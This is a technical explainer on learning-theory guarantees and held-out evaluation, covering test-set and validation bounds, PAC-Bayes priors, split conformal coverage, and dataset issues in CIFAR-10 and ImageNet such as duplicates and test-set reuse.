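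The theorem states this for any class of VC dimension d and any n up to d/2, with an error of at least about one eighth. This figure is lower than 15 points because the proof treats all the draws as different inputs. The failure affects about half of all pairs of algorithm and distribution in the construction, so it isn't confined to one strange algorithm. Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier ruled out bounds by uniform convergence, while this argument covers any formula that doesn't take the algorithm as an input.

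Gastpar and colleagues use the result to explain an earlier experiment in which Yiding Jiang and co-authors compared more than a dozen published bounds on neural networks and found none that was tight in every setting. The theorem does not show that a particular bound is loose for a particular network. It also applies only when nothing is assumed about how labels relate to inputs, and in real image data the label usually depends on what the image shows. Gastpar and colleagues concede that one might dispute whether their definitions fit existing bounds, or whether uniform tightness matters. They recommend that anyone who proposes a bound state the distributions or algorithms for which it is meant to be tight.

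### When the formula may also use the algorithm

Knowing the algorithm can be enough to estimate a model's error on new data from the training set. Someone who knows that the lucky algorithm always prefers one fixed labelling can treat that labelling as a model picked before the data, so its training error is a good estimate. Good–Turing works for the lookup table for a similar reason. But Gastpar and colleagues prove that knowing the algorithm is not always enough, and that it falls short precisely for algorithms that learn some things well.

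Their example is the class of **parity functions**. The input is a string of bits, and the label records whether the number of 1s in some hidden set of positions is odd or even. Any two parities disagree on exactly half of all strings. Suppose the strings have 21 bits, the training set contains 20 random strings, and the algorithm prefers parities that ignore the last bit. With probability about 29 per cent, exactly two parities fit the data, one that ignores the last bit and one that uses it, and the algorithm returns the one that ignores it. If all parities were equally likely to be the true one before the data were seen, these two are still equally likely, so the model risk is 0 or 50 per cent with equal probability.

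We know the algorithm here, but that does not help. Any estimate we compute is at least 25 points off in one of the two cases, so it fails on at least 14 per cent of draws. Gastpar and colleagues prove a failure rate of 32 per cent for deterministic algorithms with a preference of this kind and at least six examples. With 11 possible labels instead of two, the estimate is off by 45 points on more than 40 per cent of draws, which is hardly better than flipping a coin. Parities are a special class of functions, although some neural networks can represent them and, in particular set-ups, learn them.

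Feldman and colleagues give a construction that needs no algebra. Each of the n examples is a list of 2ⁿ + 1 bits, which is more than a million for n = 20. One position always holds a 1, and the others are fair coin flips. The algorithm selects the position with the highest average in the sample, and the task is to estimate that position's true average. With a probability of about 37 per cent, exactly one of the coin-flip positions also shows 1 in every example. The two positions then look identical in the data, so the true average of the selected one could be either 100 or 50 per cent. Picking the best of many models carries the same risk, but in this case no correction can remove it.

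According to the same paper, Gastpar and colleagues extended the negative result in 2024 to algorithms that favour other families of nearly unrelated functions. They also showed that an accurate estimate is possible when leaving out a block of k training examples barely changes the model's risk. One can then train on the other n − k examples, measure the error on the k left out, and use that as the estimate for the model trained on all n.

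## Testing the model on held-out data while the training set stays fixed

Testing a model on examples left out of its training gives a guarantee about that model's risk. Stability is needed only to carry the estimate over to a model trained on all the data.

### A fixed model and a random test set

Suppose a network trains on 50,000 images, and its owner then draws 10,000 new labelled images, the test set, from the same population distribution P. In the first section, Hoeffding's inequality failed for a learned model because the model depended on the examples used to evaluate it. Here the network is fixed before the test images are drawn, so the inequality applies. The margin at 95 per cent confidence is √(ln 40/20,000), or 1.36 percentage points.

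This calculation does not depend on how the training set was produced. For every training set, the test error is within 1.36 points of the model risk on at least 95 per cent of test sets. This includes training sets that are unrepresentative, chosen by hand, or drawn from the wrong population, whereas the guarantees in the first section hold only for most training sets. A bad training set can give the model a high risk, but the test error will then almost certainly be high too.

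For a classifier, the number of test errors follows a binomial distribution exactly, so Hoeffding's inequality is unnecessary. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, sets the upper limit at the largest error rate for which the probability of making at most the observed number of errors is at least δ. With 400 errors on 10,000 images, and the 5 per cent failure probability split equally between the upper and lower limits, the interval runs from about 3.6 to 4.4 per cent, compared with 2.6 to 5.4 per cent from Hoeffding's inequality. The binomial interval improves most on Hoeffding's at low error rates, because the number of errors then varies less than Hoeffding's inequality allows for.

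Langford also warns against the common shortcut of using the observed error rate plus or minus two estimated standard deviations as the interval. With 400 errors in 10,000 examples, it gives nearly the same interval as the binomial. With no errors, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, however small the test set. On some small public datasets, the shortcut produced limits below 0 or above 100 per cent.

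The binomial limit is almost perfectly tight, since it fails on very nearly a fraction δ of test sets unless the true error rate is very low. Once the test images are drawn, they too are fixed, and the old dispute about what the 95 per cent means applies to them. But the event in dispute is now simple: the test set happened to contain unusually few images that this model gets wrong.

Held-out examples do not train the model. Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) say in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* that practitioners typically reserve 10 to 35 per cent of their data. Langford points out that for some learning problems, training without the held-out examples raises the error from zero to 50 per cent. Learning a parity function on 21 bits is one such problem. With 28 random examples, the learner can identify the true parity with probability 99.2 per cent. If the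 learner holds out eight of them, at least two parities fit the remaining 20. If all parities were equally likely beforehand, the learner then has at most an even chance of choosing the right one, and any wrong parity errs on half of all strings.

### Choosing among many candidates

People usually train many versions of a model and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out data, which they then call a validation set. The chosen model depends on the validation examples, so the one-model inequality no longer applies to it. The class-wide argument of the first section still applies if the class is the list of candidates. In *Generalization in Deep Learning*, Kawaguchi and colleagues prove a bound of this kind. The list may depend on the training set in any way, but not on the validation set. For instance, it could contain every model, under any setting of the training options, that reaches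 99.5 per cent training accuracy at the end of an epoch.

The derivation treats the training set and the list of M candidates as fixed, with m validation examples still to come.

1. For one candidate f, take the difference between its risk R(f) and its loss on each validation example. These m differences are independent and have mean zero.
2. Let γ² be an upper limit on their variance and C one on their size. Bernstein's inequality, which resembles Hoeffding's but takes the variance into account, says that the average difference exceeds ε with probability at most exp(−mε²/(2(γ² + Cε/3))).
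3. By the union bound, some candidate's average exceeds ε with probability at most M times as much. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives, for all candidates at once with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f) ≤ validation error of f + 2C ln(M/δ)/(3m) + √(2γ² ln(M/δ)/m).

The paper's numerical example has 10,000 validation examples, δ = 0.1, C = 1 and a trillion (10¹²) candidates. The printed margins, 6.94 points in the worst case and 0.49 points in a favourable one, are wrong because they are the margins for a billion (10⁹) candidates.

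| Candidates | Limit on the variance, γ² | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 1 | 6.94 points |
| 10¹² | 1 | 7.94 points |
| 10¹² | 1/4 | 4.07 points |
| 10⁹ | 0.0025 | 0.49 points |
| 10¹² | 0.0025 | 0.59 points |

The correction hardly matters, since multiplying the number of candidates by a thousand adds only one percentage point. The choice of γ² matters more. A 0–1 loss with error rate p has variance p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4, so the worst case for a trillion candidates is about 4.1 points. Hoeffding's inequality with the same union bound gives 3.9. The favourable row assumes that practically every candidate has a true error rate below 0.25 per cent. That is plausible for the best networks on handwritten digits but not for CIFAR-10, where the same paper reports test errors above 3 per cent.

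Using the binomial distribution avoids guessing the variance. Langford's version divides δ among the candidates and computes the exact upper limit on the error rate of the one chosen. If that candidate makes 400 errors on the 10,000 examples, the limit is about 5.6 per cent, even when it was chosen from a trillion candidates.

When a search reacts to validation scores, the error bound must cover every model the search could have reached. Suppose someone tries ten variants of a network, keeps the one that scores best, tries ten variants of that, and goes on for twelve rounds. They train 120 models, but different scores would have led them to other models, and they could have reached about 1.1 trillion in all. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 3.9 points for that many models, and counting only the 120 would understate it as 1.9. If the person improvises after looking at the scores, nobody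 can list the possible models, and the bound does not apply.

Kawaguchi and colleagues conjecture that deep learning generalises partly because people search for models with low validation error. A low validation error guarantees a low risk, regardless of how many parameters the model has or how unstable its training is. But it doesn't explain why a model with such a low error exists, and the paper leaves open how people find good architectures so quickly.

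### When the held-out examples get into the model

The usual remedy for selection is a further test set that nobody looks at until the choice is final. The chosen model is then fixed before it is scored on those examples, and the margin returns to 1.36 points. If the owner changes the model after seeing a disappointing test score, the test set has become a validation set. How much repeated use has distorted scores on public benchmarks is an empirical question.

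After measuring an error of 4 per cent on 10,000 held-out images, the owner may well retrain on all 60,000, since a larger dataset usually helps. But, as after cross-validation, no images are then left to test the new model, and the interval from 3.6 to 4.4 per cent applies only to the old one. Luo and Barber showed that certifying the algorithm instead would take several training sets' worth of data.

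A modest amount of unlabelled data can extend the old model's error limit to the refitted model. Wherever the refitted model is wrong, either the old model is wrong too or the two disagree, so the refitted model's error rate is at most the old model's plus the rate of disagreement. Measuring disagreement requires only new, unlabelled inputs that neither model trained on. Suppose the two models disagree on 100 of 10,000 such inputs. The rate of disagreement is then below 1.2 per cent and the old model's error rate is below 4.4 per cent, each with 95 per cent confidence. The refitted model's error rate is therefore below 5.6 per cent with 90 per cent confidence. This limit is higher than the old model's, even if the refitted model is better.

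### Priors learned from part of the data

Some PAC-Bayesian bounds are intermediate between a training bound and a test bound. The prior must not depend on the data that the bound uses, but a prior chosen without any data tends to be far from any good network, which makes the divergence large. One solution is to split the training set in two, train a network on the first part, S₀, and use a distribution centred on that network's weights as the prior. Training then continues on all the data, but the bound counts errors only on the second part, S₁. According to *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025), Ambroladze and co-authors proposed this in 2006.

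Given S₀, the prior is fixed and S₁ is still random, so the usual theorem holds for every S₀, good or bad. To that extent the guarantee is conditional, like a test bound. The examples in S₁, however, help to train the final model as well as to judge it, and the divergence is the charge for that. *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) states the standard form. With probability at least 1 − δ over the m examples of S₁, for every posterior ρ,

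kl(q, p) ≤ (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√m/δ))/m,

where q is the average error of ρ on S₁, p is its average population risk, and kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Suppose m = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and the error on S₁ is 4 per cent. If the posterior equals the prior, the divergence is zero, S₁ is in effect a test set, and the formula limits the risk to about 4.9 per cent. The exact binomial limit for one model with that test error is 4.4 per cent. If training on S₁ moves the posterior to a divergence of 50, the error on S₁ must fall to about 2.3 per cent for the formula to match the binomial limit. A divergence of 50 is a small movement, because if the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.01, it corresponds to moving the weight vector a distance of 0.1.

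Picard-Weibel and colleagues conclude from published results that such bounds usually come close to what one would get by training on S₀ alone and testing on S₁, with almost no learning in the second stage. They call this an unduly complex way to get a test bound, and say it is not the tightest. Their theorem shows that, for a wide range of PAC-Bayesian bounds, the best value attainable with a given prior depends only on how the observed error is distributed under that prior. A prior that gives almost no weight to good models cannot lead to a good guarantee, so most of the learning has to happen before the bound is applied.

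The second stage can still contribute something. In their small example there are 500 data points and two models, one that makes no errors on them and one that errs half the time. A prior that weights them equally has an average error of 25 per cent, yet the posterior's guarantee is 6.2 per cent. (Treating the two as candidates on a validation list would give 0.7 per cent.)

Other variants try to waste less data. The certificate in *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* trains a set of classifiers on each half of the data and evaluates each set on the other half, so every example is used for both training and evaluation, but never for the same classifier. The recursive method in *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* splits the data into several parts and uses each stage's posterior as the next stage's prior. *From Privacy to Generalization* (2026) describes an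 approach, introduced by Dziugaite and Roy in 2018, that needs no split. The prior may use the whole training set if the algorithm that learns it is differentially private, meaning that changing one example barely changes the distribution of its output. Their proof needs a strict form of privacy that few practical algorithms satisfy.

### A case where the spread is exact

**Split conformal prediction** is one use of held-out data for which we can say precisely how results vary from one held-out set to another. It attaches a margin of error to each prediction of a model that has already been trained. Suppose the owner of a model that predicts house prices measures its absolute error on 1,000 new sales, the calibration set, and finds that the 901st smallest error is £30,000. For each future house, the method reports the predicted price plus or minus £30,000. If the 1,000 calibration sales and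 the next sale are i.i.d., the error on the next sale is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,001, so the interval contains the true price with probability 901/1,001, or about 90 per cent.

That 90 per cent is an average over calibration sets as well as over houses. With the calibration set fixed, the share of future prices inside the interval, called its coverage, is a single unknown number. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) also notes that coverage varies across calibration draws but is fixed once calibration is complete.

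The distribution of the coverage is the same for every model and every P, provided that ties between errors have probability zero. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) explains this using the share of future errors that are smaller than each calibration error. These shares are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the coverage is the 901st smallest of them. The k-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution.

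| Calibration examples | Distribution of coverage | Standard deviation | Share of calibration sets with coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Beta(28, 3) | 5.2 points | 15% |
| 100 | Beta(91, 10) | 3.0 points | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | Beta(901, 100) | 0.95 points | under 0.001% |

*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) shows that coverage can fall well below its average when the calibration set is small. With 30 examples, about 4 per cent of calibration sets give coverage below 80 per cent. With 1,000 examples, 95 per cent of calibration sets give coverage between 88.1 and 91.8 per cent.

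Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved the corresponding guarantee for any fixed training set. By his exact binomial formula, an owner who wants coverage of at least 90 per cent on 95 per cent of calibration sets needs the 916th smallest of the 1,000 errors, instead of the 901st, which gives that coverage only on average. The simpler version of his result, which uses Hoeffding's inequality, requires the 940th and so gives a wider interval than necessary. Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, gives a formula that accounts for the variance and falls between Vovk's exact and simpler results.

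Duchi's short proof shows why Hoeffding's inequality applies even though the threshold comes from the data. If coverage falls below, say, 86 per cent, the threshold must be below a fixed cut-off that has fewer than 86 per cent of all errors under it. At least 90 per cent of the calibration errors must then lie under the same cut-off. The cut-off depends on P and not on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the share of calibration errors under it exceeds its mean by this much.

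Vovk remarks that his bound closely resembles Langford's test-set bound, since both invert the same binomial distribution. Testing estimates the error rate of a model's fixed answers, whereas calibration sets the error rate in advance and adjusts the width of the intervals to meet it. A network trained on bad data therefore gets about the same coverage as one trained on good data, but its intervals will be wide.

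### Methods without a fixed model

Split conformal prediction, like a test set, holds out data that could be used for training, and several methods are designed to avoid this. Full conformal prediction tries each possible label for the new input, retrains on all the data plus that labelled example, and keeps the label if the model's error on the example is not among the largest. The jackknife+ trains n models, each without one example, and combines their predictions with their errors on the examples left out. CV+ does the same with K folds. For a target miscoverage of α (10 per cent in the house example), full conformal prediction guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α on average, and the jackknife+ guarantees at least 1 − 2α.

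Bian and Barber (2022), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, asked what happens to these averages once the training data are fixed. A method could cover every future example on 90 per cent of datasets and none on the other 10 per cent, and still average 90 per cent. They prove that full conformal prediction and the jackknife+ can come close to this. For any P under which no single input has positive probability, there is a regression algorithm with which these methods have coverage of at most 1/n² on at least a fraction α − 6√(ln n/n) of training sets. With α = 10 per cent and a million examples, at least about 7.8 per cent of training sets then give intervals that almost never contain the true value. With 1,000 examples the formula is negative, so the theorem gives no information.

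CV+ does better because each of its K models is trained without one fold, and so is fixed with respect to that fold. With probability at least 1 − δ, its miscoverage is at most 2α + √(2 ln(K/δ)/m), where m is the size of a fold. For 50,000 examples in ten folds, with α = 10 per cent and δ = 0.05, this bound on miscoverage is 24.6 per cent. The method's average guarantee also contains the 2α, although CV+ usually achieves coverage of about 1 − α in practice.

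The damaging algorithms in these proofs were designed for the purpose, but Bian and Barber also saw coverage vary widely in simulations of ordinary linear regression where the fit was numerically unstable. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) shows that both full conformal prediction and the jackknife+ have training-conditional coverage if the algorithm is stable enough. Users then have to argue that their particular algorithm is stable enough. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) measures how much the coverage of full conformal prediction varies in its examples, and reports the number of calibration points at which the split method's coverage would vary as much.

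### What the future examples must have in common with the test set

All these guarantees are averages over future examples. In Vovk's illustration, an overall error rate of 5 per cent may mean 10 per cent for men and none for women. Calibrating each group separately fixes this but leaves a smaller calibration set for each. With 100 calibration examples, a group's coverage has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Without assumptions, a useful guarantee for each individual input is impossible. Vovk shows that a method guaranteeing 90 per cent coverage at every input, for every P, must return infinitely long intervals at least 90 per cent of the time, except at inputs that have positive probability of recurring.

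Held-out examples must also be independent and come from the distribution the model will be used on. If the errors in the house-price example are normally distributed and grow by a fifth after calibration because the market becomes more volatile, coverage falls from about 90 to about 83 per cent. More calibration data from the old market would only make the coverage vary less around 83 per cent. Independence fails if the 1,000 sales are really 100 distinct sales, each entered ten times. The 901st smallest error is then the 91st smallest distinct one, so the coverage follows Beta(91, 10) instead of Beta(901, 100). Its average is still about 90 per cent, but its standard deviation is about three times what the owner believes.

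Ramos and colleagues distinguish two causes of distortion in the Beta distribution, changes in the future data and dependence within the calibration set. They measure the distortion by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The average coverage differs from k/(n + 1) by at most this distance.

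## Reading a bound for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet

A theorem can't establish whether a dataset's examples are independent or whether future data will differ from them, because both depend on how people collected the dataset and how they will use the model. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, collection records and several experiments provide part of this information. The procedure below uses them to work out what a published bound, or a plain test error, implies about one trained model.

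1. Name the population. Describe the images over which the risk is an average, in enough detail to tell whether a new image belongs.
2. Find what was random: the collection of the images, the split into training and test sets, the seed, or nothing.
3. Name the risk. The bound may concern the trained network, a compressed or randomised version of it, or an average over datasets or seeds.
4. Look for visible faults, both in the dataset (copies of the same image, for example) and in the bound (would it also cover a model that had only memorised its data?).
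5. Compare the bound with the error on held-out images.
6. State the conclusion in one sentence that includes the population, the source of chance and the risk.

### The population behind CIFAR-10

*The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 6,000 in each of ten classes such as frog, ship and truck. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton took them from Tiny Images, a collection of about 80 million pictures that a program had gathered by looking up some 75,000 terms in image search engines.

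The search terms were unreliable as labels, so the makers paid students by the hour to filter the images. Each student took one class and checked every image the search engines had returned for its name. A single term yielded only about 3,000 images, so the students also checked narrower terms, such as "cargo ship" and "ocean liner" for ships. They rejected drawings, pictures with several prominent objects, and pictures that most people would not describe by the name of the class. They could keep pictures of objects that were partly hidden or seen from odd angles. The makers told them that accepting a wrong image was worse than rejecting a right one. The makers then checked every label themselves, deleted images whose pixels nearly matched another's, and randomly split each class into 5,000 training and 1,000 test images.

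The population therefore consists roughly of small web pictures from before 2009, each showing one easily named object, in equal shares of ten classes. The filters probably make the images easier to classify, and they exclude some things entirely, such as pickup trucks, which belong to neither the truck class nor the automobile class. Suppose a network has an error rate of 5.84 per cent on this population, and someone uses it where 5 per cent of the pictures would have failed the students' test. If it gets half of those wrong, its overall error rate there is about 8 per cent.

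It is no longer easy to draw a fresh sample from Tiny Images, the original source of CIFAR-10. According to the UC Irvine ML Repository's *CIFAR-10* page, that dataset has been retracted because it may contain sensitive material.

### Why equal classes are not i.i.d.

CIFAR-10's training set has exactly 5,000 images in each of its ten classes. Its makers fixed these counts, so the labels are not independent, and anyone who knows the classes of 49,999 images can deduce the last one. If the 50,000 images were drawn independently from a population in which the ten classes were equally common, the number of frogs would average 5,000 with a standard deviation of about 67. The probability of getting exactly 5,000 images in every class would be about 2 in 10²⁰.

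Fixing the number of images per class breaks the i.i.d. assumption but does little harm to a test-set bound. Hoeffding's inequality requires only that the losses be independent, not that they be identically distributed. If the images within each class are independent draws, the usual margin still holds for the risk under equal class frequencies. The union bound over a set of models carries over for the same reason. Fixing the counts also makes the test error slightly less variable. Proofs that replace one training example with a fresh one, such as stability proofs, must draw the replacement from the same class.

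Equal class shares matter more when someone uses the model on other pictures. If a network gets 12 per cent of cats and 3 per cent of everything else wrong, its error rate is 3.9 per cent with ten equal classes and 7.5 per cent in a collection where half the pictures are cats.

Some experiments let the class counts vary. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) studies the effect of sample size by training networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 drawn uniformly at random, so a subset of 1,000 images contains 100 frogs on average, with a standard deviation of about 9. The largest subset is the whole training set, which has exactly 5,000 images of each class.

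### What a random split justifies

Suppose the 60,000 CIFAR-10 images are fixed and only the split into training and test sets is random. If a classifier was chosen without using any of these images, its error on the 10,000 test images is a good estimate of its error on all 60,000. At an error rate of 5 per cent, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.2 percentage points.

A trained network is different because it depends on the split. Its 50,000 training images determine which 10,000 are left for testing, so nothing is random once the training images are known. Its test error is its exact error over all the images in the pool that it did not train on, and guarantees nothing about any other image. Averaged over all possible splits, the test error equals the training method's average error on a left-out image from this pool, which is an algorithm risk with the pool as the population.

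To say anything about new images, we have to assume that the 60,000 were drawn independently from a larger population. Because the split was random, no rule put the easier images on one side. But we cannot use the test set to detect the effects of anything common to both sides, such as the search engines of the time, the students' judgement, and photographs that appeared on the web in several versions.

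ImageNet is a larger collection with classes from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning. Its makers also used search engines, and they paid online workers to confirm the labels. Most papers use the version from a 2012 competition, which has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes of unequal size. The organisers collected another 150,000 images for evaluation and split them at random into the competition's test set and a released validation set of 50,000 images, 50 for each class. The training images come from a separate round of collection, so the random split does not ensure that they resemble the validation images.

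### What "±" covers

Papers often report a test error as a mean plus or minus a standard deviation over several runs. In the 2018 paper on analytical learning theory, Kawaguchi and colleagues give 2.61 ± 0.04 per cent for their best network on CIFAR-10. They trained the same architecture five times on the same 50,000 images and tested all five networks on the same 10,000. The standard deviation therefore reflects only the randomness of training.

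The test images contribute a larger uncertainty. For an error rate of 2.61 per cent on 10,000 images, the binomial standard deviation is √(0.0261 × 0.9739/10,000), or 0.16 points, four times the reported figure. More training runs cannot reduce it, because every run is tested on the same images. If the test set contains 20 more difficult images than a typical one, all five error rates are about 0.2 points too high.

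The reported figure also suggests that the five networks mostly fail on the same images. If every image independently had a 2.61 per cent chance of an error in each run, the number of errors would have a standard deviation of about 16 between runs. The observed standard deviation was about 4. Five runs give only a rough estimate, but if the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95 per cent interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.024 to 0.115 points, which is still below the 0.16 points that 16 errors represent.

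Comparing two methods on the same test images is easier than estimating either error rate. The 2.61 per cent error rate is 58 images lower than the 3.19 per cent of a network trained with the simpler form of masking. If the two networks made unrelated errors, the standard deviation of that difference would be about 24 images. If there are only 200 images that one network gets right and the other gets wrong, the standard deviation is about 14, and the difference is four standard deviations instead of 2.4.

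The symbol can also cover other kinds of variation, so the reader has to check what changed between runs. *Escaping Parameter Space* uses three training seeds for its sample-size experiment but only one seed for dividing the data into folds, so the spread doesn't include variation from the division. None of these figures measures how much the result would change with a different set of 50,000 training images.

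### Copies of training images in the test set

CIFAR-10's creators deleted images with nearly identical pixels, but this check can miss copies with shifted colours or a different crop. To find such copies, Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, trained a small network on the training set and used its internal features to match each test image to its closest training image. One person then inspected the pairs, starting with the closest, and sorted them into exact duplicates, near-duplicates from the same camera shot, very similar images, and different images. The inspection stopped once 20 pairs in a row were judged different.

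They found 286 test images with a duplicate in the training set and 39 with a duplicate elsewhere in the test set, together 3.25 per cent of the test images. None were exact copies. Frogs had the most, with 59, and cats the fewest, with 11. In CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, 10 per cent of test images had a duplicate.

A 110-layer ResNet made no errors on the 286 CIFAR-10 test images that had a duplicate in the training set. Its error on the full test set was 5.26 per cent, or 526 images. Leaving out the duplicates raises the error only to 5.4 per cent.

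Barz and Denzler instead replaced the duplicates with new pictures from Tiny Images, and ResNet-110's error rose to 5.77 per cent. Across six architectures the average rise was 0.41 points, and only two changed places in the ranking. The replacements seem to be harder than ordinary test images. If all 325 duplicates were replaced, ResNet-110's 51 extra errors mean that it got about 16 per cent of the new images wrong. Part of the rise therefore comes from the new pictures rather than from removing the copies.

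The number of duplicates depends heavily on how a duplicate is defined. Recht and colleagues estimated that 8 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images have a duplicate in the training set. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020), whose method trains on additional pictures from Tiny Images, had to remove copies of the test images first. Tiny Images contained nearly 14 million such copies by another group's definition, but 24,000 by a stricter rule based on pixel distances and two measures of visual similarity.

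Overlap between training and test images can have little effect on measured accuracy, even in very large collections. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) trained networks on JFT-300M, a private Google collection of about 300 million images. It found that fewer than 50,000 of those images duplicated or nearly duplicated an image in any of its test sets. Accuracy barely changed when it left these copies in the training data and deleted the matching test images instead. The paper notes that others had also found near-duplicates between ImageNet's training and test images.

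Whether copies are a fault depends on the population. If the population is images on the web, a popular photograph may appear on many sites, so independent draws will sometimes return it twice, and the correct error rate includes those repeats. Someone who takes their own photographs will never submit a copy of a training image, so the 5.4 per cent error rate is more relevant to them than the 5.26 per cent.

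### New test sets and the reuse of old ones

By 2018, researchers had been choosing models by their scores on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for years. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images, following the original process as closely as they could, and scored existing networks on them. Accuracy fell by 4 to 10 percentage points. The same group tested more models and added ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

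One possible cause is that researchers had, in effect, fitted their models to the old test set. Choosing the best scorer from many networks could explain only a small part of the drop. If a million networks all had a true error rate of 5 per cent and made unrelated errors, the best score on 10,000 images would be about 1 percentage point above the true accuracy. Researchers who used each score to design the next network could in principle have inflated their scores more, but the drops would then tend to be largest for the newest and most heavily tuned models.

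The order of the models hardly changed in the experiments, and each point of accuracy gained on the old test set corresponded to 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points for ImageNet. So if a CIFAR-10 network with 93 per cent accuracy falls to 85, one with 96 per cent falls only to about 90. In the 2018 paper, Recht and colleagues therefore thought reuse of the old test set was an unlikely cause of the drop. They concluded that accuracy is sensitive to even minute changes in the distribution of images.

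Later work on ImageNet identified one such change. To build the new test set, Recht and colleagues had asked online workers whether each picture fitted its label, then chosen new pictures that workers accepted about as often as the old ones. In 2020 Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and co-authors pointed out that a handful of votes is a noisy measure. A picture that 60 per cent of all workers would accept gets at least nine votes out of ten about 5 per cent of the time. If the candidates include many such pictures, some will be mistaken for clear ones, and the new test set will be harder than its votes suggest. After correcting for this, they estimated that only 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

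These results do not invalidate a test-set bound for CIFAR-10. Its margin of 1.36 points applies to the population that produced the old test images, and a drop of several points is too large to be explained by chance in drawing those images. The new images came from a slightly different population, although the people who collected them tried carefully to match the original.

### What the random-label experiments rule out

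In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and co-authors showed that ordinary image networks can fit labels assigned at random. The same networks also reach zero training error with the natural labels of CIFAR-10, and then have a small test error. Kawaguchi and colleagues discuss why this seemed paradoxical in a 2017 paper.

With random labels in ten classes, no network can do better than 90 per cent error on new images, so a network that fits the training set perfectly has a gap of 90 points. A bound that depends only on the class of networks and the photographs has the same value for natural and random labels, so it must be at least 90 points to be valid for both. For a network with no training error on CIFAR-10, such a bound cannot guarantee an error on new images below 90 per cent, the error rate of guessing.

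Large capacity does not predict that a network will do badly on CIFAR-10. Small capacity is sufficient for a small generalisation gap, but the gap on a single dataset can be small without it.

Zhang and co-authors also found that limiting the size of the weights seemed unnecessary for a small test error, and Kawaguchi and colleagues prove a matching result for linear models. Suppose the only training input is (1, 0, 0), the only test input is (0, 1, 0), and both have the label 1. The weights (1, 1, 0) give the right answer to both, but so do (1, 1, 1000), because the third coordinate is zero in both inputs. A bound based on the length of the weight vector would be useless for the second model, although both models make the same predictions. The theorem applies to any linear model with more weights than training examples, provided that the training inputs are linearly independent and that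 the training and test inputs together don't span the input space. Such a model can fit any training labels. If some weights are right for both sets, others that make almost exactly the same predictions are arbitrarily far from them.

### A bound that would also cover a lookup table

The random-label experiments also provide a quick check on any new bound computed from training data, because a valid bound has to give a useless value for a model that has memorised random labels.

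*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) gives upper limits on the error of 30 ImageNet networks at 95 per cent confidence. The method divides the space of images into 200 regions and counts the training images in each. With randomly placed regions, the limit for a ResNet-50 is 49.8 per cent, compared with a training error of 13.1 per cent and a test error of 23.9 per cent. All 30 limits are above the corresponding test errors.

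In that version of the bound, every limit is the training error plus 36.65 points. The added amount depends on the number of images in each region and on some constants, but not on the network. Suppose the same photographs are given random labels and stored in a lookup table that answers "class 1" for any other picture. The table's training error is 0, so its limit is 36.65 per cent, but its error on new, randomly labelled photographs is 99.9 per cent, because there are 1,000 classes. The theorem applies to this table because it assumes only that the examples are i.i.d. and the loss is bounded, and it allows the model to depend on the training data. The theorem therefore cannot be correct as stated.

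The mistake is in a step that holds the trained model fixed and then treats the training images in each region as fresh draws, whose average loss equals the model's true loss there. The first section ruled out this substitution. The limits exceed the test errors of 30 good networks, but this is no evidence for the theorem, because a good network's test error is usually less than its training error plus 36.65 points.

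### One published bound, line by line

*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) gives an upper bound of 17.36 ± 0.20 per cent on the error rate of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, at 99 per cent confidence. The network's test error is 5.84 ± 0.16 per cent.

The bound uses a surrogate, in this case a second network whose error is easier to bound. As with the refitted model earlier, the ResNet-18's error is at most the surrogate's error plus the rate at which the two networks disagree. New, unlabelled images are enough to measure that rate. Bazinet and colleagues tried several kinds of surrogate.

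| Surrogate | Bound on the error of the ResNet-18 |
|---|---|
| Network trained on a random subset of the images | 17.36 ± 0.20% |
| Randomised network with a PAC-Bayesian bound | 28.13 ± 1.55% |
| Compressed network | 35.06 ± 0.40% |
| Network trained on examples that an algorithm picked as it learned | 57.13 ± 2.71% |
| Network trained on the best of several other deliberately chosen subsets | 81.72 ± 0.69% |

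**The population.** The theorem assumes i.i.d. examples from an unnamed distribution. For CIFAR-10, that means the filtered web pictures described above, in equal shares.

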